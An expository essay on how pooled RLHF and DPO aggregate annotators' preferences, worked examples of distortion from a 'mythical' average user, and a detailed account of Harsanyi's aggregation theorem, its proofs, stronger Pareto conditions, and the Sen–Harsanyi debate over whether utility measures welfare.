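# Harsanyi's aggregation theorem and distortion bounds: how far RLHF can fall from the utilitarian optimum

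## Pooled comparisons and the utilitarian yardstick

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on many people's judgments about which of two responses is better. The standard version fits one reward function to all of these judgments, then trains the model to score well on that function, even though the people may want quite different things.

Economists and philosophers have argued over a closely related step for seventy years. In 1955 John Harsanyi proved his aggregation theorem, which shows that under certain conditions a society's preferences must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Researchers in a separate literature use the sum as a yardstick and study how much average utility a procedure can lose when its only information is people's choices. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) applied that analysis systematically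 to RLHF, and further results have followed quickly.

RLHF is one part of how developers train current models. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides training after pretraining into instruction tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. RLHF is the main method for preference tuning. It shapes tone, style and the other qualities that have no answer key, which are also the ones reasonable people disagree about.

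### From comparisons to a policy

A developer gives an instruction-tuned model a prompt, samples two responses and shows both to an annotator, who picks the better one. Lambert reports that professional workforces produce most of this data for the best-known models, though some companies also collect choices from ordinary users. Language models now supply part of the feedback in place of people, but the size of that part is not public for the latest models.

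To turn choices into scores, the developer needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives the probability that a person with utility function u prefers response x to response y:

P(x over y) = σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

The function σ is the logistic curve, which turns any number into a probability. The parameter β, the inverse temperature, measures how reliably choices follow utility. If utilities run from 0 to 1 and β is 5, a person picks the response she values more 99% of the time when the utility gap is 1, and 62% of the time when it is 0.1. When the gap is zero, she picks each response half the time.

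The developer then looks for the reward function r that makes the recorded choices most probable:

choose r to maximise the sum, over all comparisons, of log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

This formula has no term for who made the comparison, which is what "pooled" preference learning means. It depends only on differences in score, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, and the scale of r absorbs β. If every annotator had the same utility function u and chose according to the Bradley–Terry model, enough comparisons would recover r = βu plus a constant.

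The last step trains the language model against r. A policy, written π, is the model's probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The reference policy π₀ is the model before preference tuning. Training looks for a policy with a high expected reward that stays near π₀:

choose π to maximise (expected r under π) − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

KL divergence measures how far one distribution has moved from another: it is the average, under π, of log(π(y)/π₀(y)). It equals zero when the two policies coincide. If π₀ gives two responses equal chances, a policy that always returns the first one sits at a divergence of log 2, about 0.69. The weight λ sets the price of moving. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for charging it: the reward model is accurate only near the kind of text on which annotators passed judgment, and without a charge the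 model may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. (They write β for this weight, which has nothing to do with the β of choice reliability.)

The best policy for this objective multiplies each reference probability π₀(y) by e^(r(y)/λ) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. When λ is small, even a slight difference in reward shifts a lot of probability. Gölz and colleagues replace the penalty on divergence with a hard cap, which lets them compare training methods on equal terms, and they show that the two formulations are equivalent.

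Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has an objective equivalent to that of RLHF but doesn't need a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula for the best policy to express the reward in terms of the policy, as r(y) = λ log(π(y)/π₀(y)) plus a constant that is the same for every response to the prompt. The constant cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, so the developer can fit π to the comparisons directly. This takes less compute than RLHF and is simpler to run. In the setting of Gölz and colleagues, where the policy can be any distribution over responses, the two methods lose the same amount of utility.

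### Utility, lotteries and the average

An ordinal utility function records only how a person ranks the options. If someone ranks x above y above z, the utilities 3, 2, 1 and 100, 2, 1 represent that ranking equally well. A cardinal utility function also captures the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities, so only its zero point and unit are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive a cardinal utility scale from a person's choices among lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. If x has utility 1 and z has utility 0, and the person is indifferent between getting y for certain and a 90% chance of x with z otherwise, then y has utility 0.9. In *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies his book, Lambert lists the conditions the construction requires: completeness (the person can rank any two lotteries),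 transitivity (the ranking has no cycles), continuity (no outcome is infinitely better than another) and independence (mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, doesn't change their order). A person who meets these conditions behaves as if maximising expected utility. Lambert adds that RLHF relies on this result to justify a scalar reward.

The talk of lotteries suits language models better than one might expect. For a single prompt, a policy simply is a lottery: the user sends the prompt and gets one draw from the distribution. Her utility for the policy is the probability-weighted average of her utilities for the responses. Average utility takes the mean of that figure over all users:

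AvgUtil(π) = Σ π(y) · (mean over users of u(y))

where the sum runs over responses. Gölz and colleagues present a high average as a minimal requirement for a model that serves people with diverse preferences, and as a test of fairness it is indeed weak, since a policy can do well on average while serving some group badly. It still asks for a good deal of information. It needs every user's utilities on a cardinal scale, and it needs the units to match across people.

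A choice between two responses shows which one the annotator preferred, but not by how much. Some interfaces also ask for strength of preference. Early work at Anthropic used an eight-point scale, from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other, but Lambert notes that training reduced each answer to a binary label. Under the Bradley–Terry model, choice frequencies retain some cardinal information, because people choose less consistently when the utility gap is small. If one annotator answered the same question hundreds of times, independently each time, her choice frequencies could be used to estimate her utility gap multiplied by β. But real datasets contain perhaps one answer per person per question. The Bradley–Terry formula also does not guarantee that a scale inferred from these frequencies agrees with one inferred from gambles.

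The annotators who compare responses may also differ from the users whose welfare counts. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that a reward model has to generalise from the sampled annotators to the wider population, as well as to responses nobody compared and prompts nobody tried. The theory mostly sets these problems aside. Gölz and colleagues treat one prompt at a time and assume that each annotator is a random draw from the users. Their results therefore describe what goes wrong even when the sampling is right, which it may not be when a workforce labels to a client's written instructions.

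### What a split vote can mean

Suppose that 60 of 100 annotators choose x and 40 choose y. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes two explanations for the split. It may be noise, meaning unwanted variation that hides a true label, because annotators were tired or the guidelines were unclear. In that case, better guidelines would shrink the minority. Or the question may have led annotators to draw on their own beliefs and experience, in which case the minority reflects a real difference that more careful annotation would not remove.

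Standard RLHF allows only the first explanation. Halpern and colleagues observe that it treats annotators as interchangeable and conflicting choices as noisy observations of one common truth. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists this among the pipeline's built-in assumptions. It also questions the earlier assumption that annotators have preferences to report, since some may have had none until they were asked. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites evidence that people do want different things from chatbots. PRISM, a dataset with 1,500 participants from 75 countries, found that their preferences were subjective and dependent on context, which is hard to attribute to inattention.

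*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) models both kinds of disagreement as "hidden context", which is anything that affects an annotator's choice but is not given to the reward model. Examples include a lapse of attention and the annotator's identity. If the data don't record who made each choice, nobody can separate the two kinds afterwards, because a group of annotators who each waver and a group split between firm opponents can produce the same win rate (the share of comparisons between two responses that the first one wins).

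### One prompt, two blocs

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of an assistant that helps American high-school students apply to college. The company asks its customers, most of them from high-income families, whether they want information about the Pell Grant, a federal aid programme for low-income students. Most would rather see something else, so training teaches the assistant to mention the grant less. This benefits the majority slightly but greatly harms the students who depend on the grant.

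In a hypothetical example, response G describes the grant and response N uses the space for other advice. Four-fifths of the annotators come from high-income families and value N at 0.2 and G at 0. The remaining fifth value G at 1 and N at 0. Everyone chooses with β = 5.

A high-income annotator then picks N 73% of the time, and a low-income annotator picks it less than 1% of the time. N wins 59% of the pooled comparisons. With only two responses, the fitted reward gap is the log-odds of that win rate, or 0.35 in favour of N. Dividing by β converts this gap to 0.07 on the utility scale.

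So the reward model describes a student who finds N very slightly better than G, but no actual student has that preference. Four-fifths of them favour N by nearly three times that margin, and the others favour G by the full width of the scale. Gölz and colleagues call this composite a "mythical" user, and RLHF then optimises for that user. If the reference policy gives each response half the time and λ is 0.1, the tuned policy returns N 97% of the time. Average utility falls from 0.18 before tuning to 0.16, whereas a policy that always returned G would have delivered 0.20.

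Nothing went wrong in the fitting, which reproduces the 59% exactly. The trouble is that very different populations produce the same 59%:

| Annotators | Win rate of N | Average utility of N | Average utility of G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% prefer N by 0.2, 20% prefer G by 1; β = 5 for all | 59% | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| The same blocs, but the 80% prefer N by 1 and choose carelessly, with β = 1 | 59% | 0.80 | 0.20 |
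| Everyone prefers N by 0.07; β = 5 | 59% | 0.07 | 0 |

G is the better response on average in the first population, and N is better in the other two. The first two populations differ only in why the high-income annotators choose inconsistently. They may care little and choose carefully, or care a great deal and choose carelessly. The Bradley–Terry formula contains only the product of β and the utility gap, so even a complete record of each person's choices could not distinguish these two cases. Gölz and colleagues exclude the second case by assuming that every user has the same β and that utilities lie between 0 and 1. This substantial assumption in effect makes reliability of choice a common measure of how much people care.

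### Whether to add, and what pooling costs

The verdict for G in the first row depends on adding one student's 0.2 to another student's 1. This needs justification because a von Neumann–Morgenstern scale has no natural unit. If we stretch each high-income student's scale so that her favourite response counts as 1, N wins by 0.8 to 0.2, though no student's preferences have changed. The first question is whether we are justified in combining different people's reward functions in a weighted sum, and where the weights would come from. Harsanyi's theorem is the best-known argument that we are. It starts from conditions on preferences over lotteries, and it can apply here because a policy is a lottery over responses.

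If the sum is legitimate, the next question is how much pooling loses, given that the developer never observes the separate utility functions. Ratings on a shared scale would reduce the problem, because Siththaranjan and colleagues show that least-squares regression on utilities converges to the average. Comparisons don't allow this regression, and the developer can't use them to sort annotators into types and then average over the types. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices alone cannot identify the mix of preferences in a population, and that doing so requires rankings of three or more responses.

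Researchers express the loss as distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a method achieves. Gölz and colleagues found that RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β when the policy must stay near the reference model. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* found a fairly moderate loss unless the compared responses were very unlike those the model gave before tuning.

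## Harsanyi's theorem: statement, proof and example

Harsanyi published the theorem in 1955, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. By then, economists of the Pareto school had discredited the idea of social welfare as a sum of measurable, comparable utilities. Abram Bergson had proposed replacing it with a social welfare function of any mathematical form, which each writer could choose to suit his own value judgments. Harsanyi argued that when the options are lotteries, a few modest conditions imply that social welfare must take the form of a sum of individual utilities.

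In *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) find three arguments for adding utilities in a single paper by Harsanyi. The impartial-observer theorem is based on what someone would choose while imagining himself in each person's place, and the separability theorem does not use probabilities. The third argument is the aggregation theorem. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, quotes Harsanyi's later view that it gives less insight into morality than the impartial-observer theorem but rests on "almost trivial" philosophical assumptions.

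### The premises and the conclusion

Take n people and a finite set of outcomes, such as the possible responses to one prompt. Someone ranks the lotteries over these outcomes on everyone's behalf. Authors variously write of society, a moral observer or a social planner; the planner is the easiest to picture. The theorem has three premises:

1. Each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the expected-utility axioms.
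2. The planner's preferences over lotteries satisfy them too.
3. Pareto indifference: whenever every person is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the planner.

Lambert lists the four expected-utility axioms: completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Hänni (2023), in *Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem*, states continuity in a form that leads directly to a utility scale: if a person ranks q between p and r, some mixture of p and r is exactly as good to her as q.

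The argument below relies mainly on independence, which a coin toss can motivate. Suppose someone chooses between p and q before the toss. She gets r on heads whatever she chose, and she gets her choice on tails. Her choice matters only on tails, so she should choose p exactly when she prefers p to q outright.

Continuity implies that an agent is indifferent between each outcome and some gamble between her best and worst outcomes. The chance of the best outcome in that gamble is her utility for the original outcome. Independence allows her to substitute these gambles for the outcomes inside any lottery. The lottery then reduces to a single gamble between the best and worst outcomes, in which the chance of the best equals the lottery's expected utility. She prefers a larger chance of the best outcome, so she ranks lotteries by expected utility.

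The axioms therefore give each person i a utility function uᵢ and the planner a utility function W, with

uᵢ(p) = Σ p(y) · uᵢ(y) and W(p) = Σ p(y) · W(y)

where the sums run over outcomes. Harsanyi's conclusion is that there are numbers w₀, w₁, …, wₙ such that, for every outcome and hence for every lottery,

W = w₀ + w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

Weymark (1994), in *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem with Alternative Pareto Principles*, calls this Harsanyi's Aggregation Equation. The constant w₀ only shifts the zero point of the planner's scale. Weymark points out that Pareto indifference is the only link between the planner's preferences and everyone else's. None of the three premises involves addition, and a planner could accept them all without thinking about summing utilities.

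The lotteries here have known probabilities that everyone accepts. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, report that the result fails when people disagree about the probabilities. Mongin proved in the 1990s that the planner then can't both respect the Pareto condition and maximise her own subjective expected utility. This difficulty doesn't arise for a single prompt, since the model's sampling probabilities are a matter of fact.

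### Four responses

Suppose a model can return four responses, with these utilities for two people:

| Response | Person 1 | Person 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 1 |
| c | 0 | 0 |
| d | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A policy that returns a half the time and b half the time gives each person an expected utility of 0.5. A policy that always returns d does the same. Both people are indifferent between the two policies, so by Pareto indifference the planner is too. She also maximises expected utility, so she values the coin flip at the average of her values for a and b. Therefore

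W(d) = ½W(a) + ½W(b)

Let w₀ = W(c), w₁ = W(a) − W(c) and w₂ = W(b) − W(c). The weighted sum then matches the planner's values for a, b and c, which is always possible because there are three free numbers for three responses. For d, the sum is W(c) + ½(W(a) − W(c)) + ½(W(b) − W(c)), which simplifies to the average of W(a) and W(b). If the planner values a at 3, b at 2 and c at 1, she must value d at 2.5, and her weights are 2 for person 1 and 1 for person 2.

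A planner who cares about equality might value a and b at 0.5 each and d at 0.6, because d treats the two people alike. She has to give up one of the premises, though she has some choice about which. If she values the coin flip at 0.5, as an expected-utility maximiser would, she prefers d to the coin flip even though both people are indifferent between them, which violates Pareto indifference.

Alternatively, she may consider the coin flip fair too and rank it equal to d. She then prefers the coin flip to either a or b for certain, which violates independence. The coin flip differs from a only when it yields b, so she can prefer it to a only if she prefers b to a. By the same reasoning, she can prefer it to b only if she prefers a to b, which is a contradiction. Peitler and Schlag use this argument to show that two well-known bargaining solutions, Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky, don't correspond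 to any ranking that satisfies the expected-utility axioms. When two people can divide a fixed total of utility in any proportion, both solutions select the equal split over either extreme. Whether a planner should give up this concern for fairness is a separate dispute about the premises.

### The proof

The general argument extends what happened to d. For each lottery p, write down the list of everyone's expected utilities:

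v(p) = (u₁(p), u₂(p), …, uₙ(p))

Mixing two lotteries mixes their lists in the same proportions, because each person maximises expected utility. In the example, the attainable lists fill a triangle with corners (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1), and d is at the midpoint of the edge from (1,0) to (0,1).

If two lotteries have the same list, every person is indifferent between them, and so, by Pareto indifference, is the planner. Her value for a lottery therefore depends only on its list, so W(p) = f(v(p)) for some function f. At this stage f could still be a product, a minimum or some other function. The only restriction so far on Bergson's welfare function is that it must take people's utilities as its only inputs.

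The planner's own expected-utility axioms remove that freedom. Take two attainable lists x = v(p) and y = v(q), and mix them with probability t on the first. Then

f(tx + (1 − t)y) = W(tp + (1 − t)q) = tW(p) + (1 − t)W(q) = tf(x) + (1 − t)f(y)

So f respects mixtures. This rules out the minimum, for example, which is 0 at both (1,0) and (0,1) but 0.5 halfway between them.

Finally, a function that respects mixtures on a convex set must be affine, meaning it is a constant plus a weighted sum. Mongin uses this as a standard lemma, as do d'Aspremont and Mongin in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*. With finitely many outcomes, proving it takes only some algebra, and Peitler and Schlag give a version that assumes no outside theorems.

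We pick as many responses as possible whose lists are independent, meaning that no list is a combination of the others with coefficients that add up to one. Because the lists are independent, some constant and set of weights reproduce the planner's value for every picked response. Each leftover response has a list that is a combination of the picked responses' lists, with coefficients that add up to one, though some may be negative. If we move the negative terms to the other side and divide both sides by their common total, each side becomes a lottery, and the two lotteries have the same list. The planner must be indifferent between them, so her value for the leftover response is the same combination of her values for the picked ones. The weighted sum plus the constant satisfies the same equation, so it also equals her value for the leftover response.

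A fifth response, e, with utilities (1,1), shows how a negative coefficient behaves. Its list equals that of a plus that of b minus that of c. Moving c across gives two coin flips, one between e and c and the other between a and b. In the e–c flip, both people get what they want or neither does. In the a–b flip exactly one of them does. Each person faces an even chance of 1 or 0 in either case and is indifferent, so the planner must be as well. That gives W(e) + W(c) = W(a) + W(b), or

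W(e) − W(a) = W(b) − W(c)

The left side is the value of person 2's gain when person 1 already has hers, and the right side is its value when person 1 has nothing. Since the two are equal, the value of one person's gain can't depend on how the other is doing. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk base their informal derivation on this comparison, using fruit instead of responses. It probably shows most clearly where the addition comes from. People who care only about their own prospects are indifferent to whether their luck is correlated with a neighbour's, so Pareto indifference requires the planner to be indifferent too.

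Hänni, drawing on a 1992 proof by Peter Hammond, proves the result geometrically instead. Each utility function is treated as a vector with one entry per response. If the planner's vector is not a combination of the people's vectors and a constant vector, some part of it is perpendicular to all of them. We can then take a policy that returns every response equally often and shift its probabilities slightly in that perpendicular direction. The probabilities still sum to one and each person's expected utility stays the same, but the planner's rises, which contradicts Pareto indifference.

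In the four-response example, moving in the perpendicular direction takes probability from a and b in equal amounts and adds it to d. Starting at 25% each, the policy might move to 20% for a, 20% for b, 25% for c and 35% for d. Each person's expected utility is 0.375 before and after the change. The equality-minded planner, who values d at 0.6 and a and b at 0.5 each, gains 0.01.

### When Pareto indifference rules nothing out

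Without d, only a, b and c remain, so person 1's expected utility is the probability that a policy returns a, and person 2's is the probability that it returns b. The two people can never both be indifferent between two different policies, so Pareto indifference does not constrain the planner. The formula fits any values she assigns to the three responses. For example, she could value c, which benefits neither person, at 1 and the others at 0, and her utility would be W = 1 − u₁ − u₂.

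The number of equations that Pareto indifference imposes on the planner's values can be found from a table with one column per response, a row of ones, and a row of utilities for each person. If the table has m columns and r linearly independent rows, there are m − r equations. The four-response example has m = 4 and r = 3, so there is one equation, the one for d. With only a, b and c, there are none. Peitler and Schlag treat this case separately in their proof, where the weighted sum exists "trivially" and Pareto indifference isn't needed.

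The result also depends on which responses remain. If a, b and d remain instead, the two utilities add up to 1 for each response, so the table has only two independent rows. The planner must again value d halfway between a and b.

In the college-application example, there are two responses and two opposed blocs, so m and r are both 2. A planner who favours the grant response and one who favours the other can each claim to be maximising a weighted sum, and the theorem gives no reason to side with either. A planner can therefore satisfy Harsanyi's conclusion without being committed to utilitarianism. For a real prompt, Pareto indifference does exclude some rankings, because a language model has vastly more possible responses than users.

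### What stronger conditions add

The basic theorem does not restrict the signs of the weights. Hänni notes that a planner with W = −(u₁ + … + uₙ), who wants the opposite of what everybody wants, satisfies Pareto indifference. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that Harsanyi had already suggested a stronger condition in a footnote to his 1955 paper.

The fullest treatment is Weymark (1991), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*. Pivato, in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, condenses its results into a single theorem:

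| Condition | In words | Effect on the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto indifference | If everyone is indifferent between p and q, so is the planner | Weights exist, with any sign |
| Semistrong Pareto | If everyone finds p at least as good as q, so does the planner | Some set of non-negative weights fits |
| Strong Pareto | Semistrong Pareto, and if in addition someone prefers p, so does the planner | Some set of positive weights fits |
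| Independent prospects, added to any of the above | For each person there are two lotteries that she alone is not indifferent between | The weights are unique up to a common factor |

Semistrong Pareto excludes the perverse planner but still allows one who ignores person 2, or one who gives everyone a weight of zero and so is indifferent among all options. Strong Pareto excludes those planners too. With only a, b and c available, it requires the planner to rank a and b above c, which makes both weights positive but leaves their ratio up to her.

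Independent prospects is a condition on the people, not on the planner, and it makes the weights easy to read off. Suppose person i prefers p to q while everyone else is indifferent. All the other terms cancel, leaving

W(p) − W(q) = wᵢ · (uᵢ(p) − uᵢ(q))

Dividing gives wᵢ. Under semistrong Pareto the left side can't be negative, so the weight can't be either, and under strong Pareto both are positive. The four-response example satisfies the condition because only person 1 cares about the difference between a and c, and only person 2 cares about the difference between b and c. The weights are unique "up to a common factor" because the unit of the planner's scale is arbitrary.

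When the independent prospects condition fails, the semistrong and strong results still hold but are harder to prove. Hänni proves the semistrong one with a separating hyperplane. If the planner's vector lies outside the set of non-negative combinations of the people's vectors plus a constant, some shift of probability leaves everyone at least as well off but makes the planner worse off, which violates semistrong Pareto.

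In that case, strong Pareto guarantees that at least one set of weights fitting the planner's preferences is positive, but other sets that fit may include zero or negative weights. Suppose two people have the same utility function u and the planner's is also u. Weights of ½ and ½ describe her preferences, but so do 1 and 0, or 2 and −1. In a large population, independent prospects fails if even two users share the same preferences, and we can then infer from the planner's ranking at most the total weight of each like-minded group. Independent prospects also requires more outcomes than people, so with four responses, the weights can be unique for at most three people.

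### Repairs to the original proof

According to Peitler and Schlag, Harsanyi's own proof contains a mistake, and later authors supplied various replacements. D'Aspremont and Mongin observe more specifically that Harsanyi used the independent prospects condition in the proof without listing it among his assumptions, which may be the same mistake. That condition guarantees that one person's utility can vary while everyone else's stays fixed. An argument that isolates people one at a time needs such variation, which isn't possible in many populations.

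Zoltan Domotor in 1979 and Kim Border in 1981 showed that the theorem doesn't need the independent prospects condition. Mongin notes that most early proofs had also assumed that particular combinations of utilities were attainable, and that his 1989 paper with Thierry Coulhon found these assumptions unnecessary. D'Aspremont and Mongin credit that paper and Fishburn's *On Harsanyi's utilitarian cardinal welfare theorem* with using independent prospects to make the weights unique. Without the condition, the planner's utility is still a weighted sum, but the weights are not unique.

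*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that when a decision-maver violates the Pareto condition only slightly, her utility function is still close to a weighted sum of individual utilities. The four-response example makes this plausible, since a planner who rates d 0.02 above the average of a and b departs from a weighted sum by 0.02 on one response and matches it on the rest. The result is reassuring if Harsanyi's premises roughly hold, but less helpful for a planner who rejects one of them on principle, because her departures needn't be small.

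### One fixed set of preferences

Weymark stresses that the theorem is a single-profile result, meaning that it describes how one ranking by the planner relates to one set of individual preferences. The weights come from the planner's ranking, and Harsanyi's premises don't specify what they should be.

The premises also don't require the planner to keep the same weights when people's preferences change. Suppose the planner weighs two people equally today. Tomorrow person 1 develops a liking for response b, and the planner's new ranking fits weights of 5 and 1. The premises hold on both days because none of them relates one day's ranking to the other's. The weights also depend on the scale chosen for each person. If person 1's utilities are rescaled from 0–1 to 0–10, dividing person 1's weight by 10 leaves the planner's ranking unchanged.

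Amartya Sen objected that a foundation for utilitarianism should settle the weights independently of the utilities to be added (he also doubted that those utilities measure welfare). Mongin answered the objection about weights with a multi-profile version of the theorem, which considers a rule that returns a ranking for any set of von Neumann–Morgenstern utility functions, rather than a single ranking. Mongin requires every such ranking to satisfy the expected-utility axioms and Pareto indifference. To link the rankings, he also requires that the ranking of two lotteries depend only on people's utilities for those two. If there are at least three outcomes, the same weights then apply to every set of utility functions.

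The weights in that version can still be unequal. To get the equal weights of classical utilitarianism, Mongin needs a symmetry condition, which requires that swapping two people's utility functions leave the ranking unchanged. He argues that, strictly speaking, such a condition can't be stated for a single profile, because it compares the planner's rankings before and after the swap.

Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and relative utilitarianism*, nevertheless derive equal weights within Harsanyi's single-profile setting. They require the planner to be indifferent between two lotteries whenever two people have opposite preferences of equal strength and everyone else is indifferent. To compare strength of preference between people, they scale each person's utility from 0 for her worst outcome to 1 for her best. The four-response example already uses this scaling. Under this extra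 condition, the planner must be indifferent between a and b, and since d lies halfway between them, all three responses tie.

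## Whether the weighted sum measures welfare

Karni and Weymark's equal weights matter morally only if the utilities being added measure how well people's lives go, on a scale common to everyone. Harsanyi believed they did, and he presented his theorem as a justification of utilitarianism. Earlier utilitarians had offered little argument for summing. Greaves notes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that Bentham told his readers to sum people's pleasures and pains without arguing for it, and that Mill barely stated that they should be summed.

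Sen thought Harsanyi had not filled the gap, and through the 1970s the two argued about what the sum means, taking the premises for granted. Peter Diamond had attacked one of those premises in 1967 because it gives a planner no reason to prefer a fair lottery to handing a prize to one person outright.

### Choices among lotteries and amounts of welfare

A von Neumann–Morgenstern utility represents how someone chooses among lotteries. Sen objected that Harsanyi had "no independent concept of individual utilities" and so could not show that social welfare was the sum of anything utilitarians cared about.

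Suppose, as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk do, that a person's utility is the square root of her welfare. Welfare of 16 then has utility 4, and welfare of 4 has utility 2. A coin flip between welfare of 16 and 0 has an expected utility of ½ · 4 + ½ · 0 = 2, so she is indifferent between the flip and a guaranteed welfare of 4. The flip's average welfare is 8, so she would give up half of the average for certainty, which the expected-utility axioms allow.

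Now take two such people and a planner who adds their utilities with equal weights:

| Response | Welfare of persons 1 and 2 | Total welfare | Sum of utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 16 and 0 | 16 | 4 |
| y | 4 and 4 | 8 | 4 |
| z | 8 and 8 | 16 | 5.66 |

The planner is indifferent between x and y, although x contains twice as much welfare as y. She also prefers z to x, although the two contain the same amount. She satisfies all of Harsanyi's premises, but she is a prioritarian, meaning she thinks a gain in welfare matters more the worse off the recipient is. If utility were the square of welfare, a planner could satisfy the same premises while favouring people who were already well off.

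Gustafsson and Kowalczyk concede Sen's point but also draw a positive result from the example. The planner accepts 4 for each person in place of 16 for one of them, and each person accepts a certain 4 in place of an even chance of 16. Both trades follow from the same square root. If everyone shares one utility function and has equal weight, the planner's aversion to inequality in welfare must match people's aversion to risk in welfare. A prioritarian who accepts Harsanyi's premises therefore can't also hold that people should be neutral about risks to their own welfare.

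Weymark pressed a related objection about the mathematical form. The axioms concern only which lottery a person prefers, so any increasing function of her expected utility represents her preferences equally well. Suppose all utilities are non-negative and a planner ranks lotteries by the sum of two people's expected utilities. If we square each person's expected utility and call the results v₁ and v₂, the planner's ranking stays the same, but its formula becomes √v₁ + √v₂. The formula is no longer a plain sum, even though nobody's preferences have changed, so it's hard to see why the plain sum should matter morally.

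Mongin's partial answer is that a planner may want to know people's attitudes to risk as well as their rankings, and the standard measure of risk aversion is preserved only if she keeps the usual utility scale, changing at most its zero and unit. That is a reason to record utility this way, but it doesn't show that differences in utility measure how strongly someone prefers one thing to another. Luce and Raiffa called that inference a "fallacy" in their 1957 textbook on game theory. Mongin adds that the empirical evidence is also mostly against it, and concludes that only a normative argument could justify it.

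### Grounds for treating utility as welfare

Harsanyi's direct reply to Sen was impatient. In a passage that Greaves quotes, he says that a planner who maximises a weighted sum of these utilities but declines to call them welfare is a utilitarian engaged in a "camouflage operation". This doesn't really meet the objection, because the planner in the table isn't disguising utilitarianism. She openly accepts lower total welfare to help the worse off.

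Harsanyi had a better argument elsewhere, where Mongin quotes him as saying that gambles are only a means of estimation, and that their real purpose is to find out how much importance a person attaches to different things. On this view, the risks someone will run to get something are evidence of how much it matters to her. That seems right but incomplete, because a cautious person who cares a great deal may accept the same gamble as a bold person who cares less, and we can't distinguish them from the gamble alone.

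The philosopher John Broome examined a principle that would settle the matter. Bernoulli's hypothesis holds that one prospect is at least as good for a person as another exactly when its expected welfare is at least as great. Utility must then be a linear function of welfare, which rules out the square root. The hypothesis also implies that a 50-50 gamble between doubling one's welfare and losing it all is always as good for a person as not gambling, which Broome himself thought implausible at first sight.

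Gustafsson and Kowalczyk sketch an indirect argument for the hypothesis. If the planner must also be impartial, everyone must have essentially the same utility function of welfare, and so the same attitude to risk. Risk neutrality then seems the natural candidate, because it favours neither caution nor daring. The argument isn't very strong, since everyone could just as consistently be mildly cautious.

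Perhaps welfare has no definite amounts until somebody defines them. Greaves compares welfare to the size of a box. We can tell that one box is bigger than another, but "twice as big" could mean twice the side length, the face area or the volume. She argues that "well-being" was similarly indeterminate before decision theory, and that Harsanyi was entitled to make it precise using gambles. Sen thought he could judge the size of a welfare gap by his own sense of it, whereas Harsanyi apparently wanted a procedure for measuring it. Greaves thinks neither approach satisfactorily explains how words get their content, and she calls the quarrel a semantic "storm in a teacup". If she is right about the indeterminacy, there was never a fact about whether utility "really" was welfare.

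Gambles aren't the only way to supply the missing amounts. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk go through several others:

- The time trade-off method, which health economists use, gives a state the value 1/n if n years in it are as good as one year in a good state. This assumes that welfare adds up over time, with no diminishing returns to a longer life.
- The person trade-off method compares numbers of people in different states. It assumes that welfare adds up across people, so nobody can use it to defend adding.
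- Counting just-noticeable differences in pleasure assumes hedonism, and it implies that a more sensitive person gains more from the same rise in income.

These assumptions are at least as open to dispute as Bernoulli's hypothesis, and this helps Harsanyi. But a critic who measures welfare in years could still reject his sum without misusing the word "welfare". In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) responds to Broome and Mathias Risse, who use measurement theory to defend Harsanyi. He grants that they noticed a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he does not accept that it gives Harsanyi the normative case he needs.

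Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, try to avoid defining welfare in terms of gambles. They start with a classical utilitarian who ranks riskless outcomes by total welfare and has no view about risk. They assume only that each person's welfare and utility rank these outcomes in the same order, a condition the square root satisfies. Then they ask whether this utilitarian could extend his ranking to lotteries while meeting Harsanyi's premises.

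He couldn't meet the premises with the two people in the table. If he met them, Harsanyi's theorem would imply that his ranking fits b₁√(welfare of 1) + b₂√(welfare of 2) for some weights b₁ and b₂. He is indifferent between giving 16 to person 1 and giving 16 to person 2, so both weights must equal some number b. But he is also indifferent between x and z, and the formula gives 4b for x and 5.66b for z. These are equal only if b = 0, and then he would be indifferent among all outcomes.

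Fleurbaey and Mongin prove the general case, assuming a continuous range of outcomes and enough diversity among people. If the utilitarian can extend his ranking in this way, each person's welfare must be a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility. Any other planner who meets Harsanyi's premises must then maximise a weighted sum of welfare, possibly with unequal weights.

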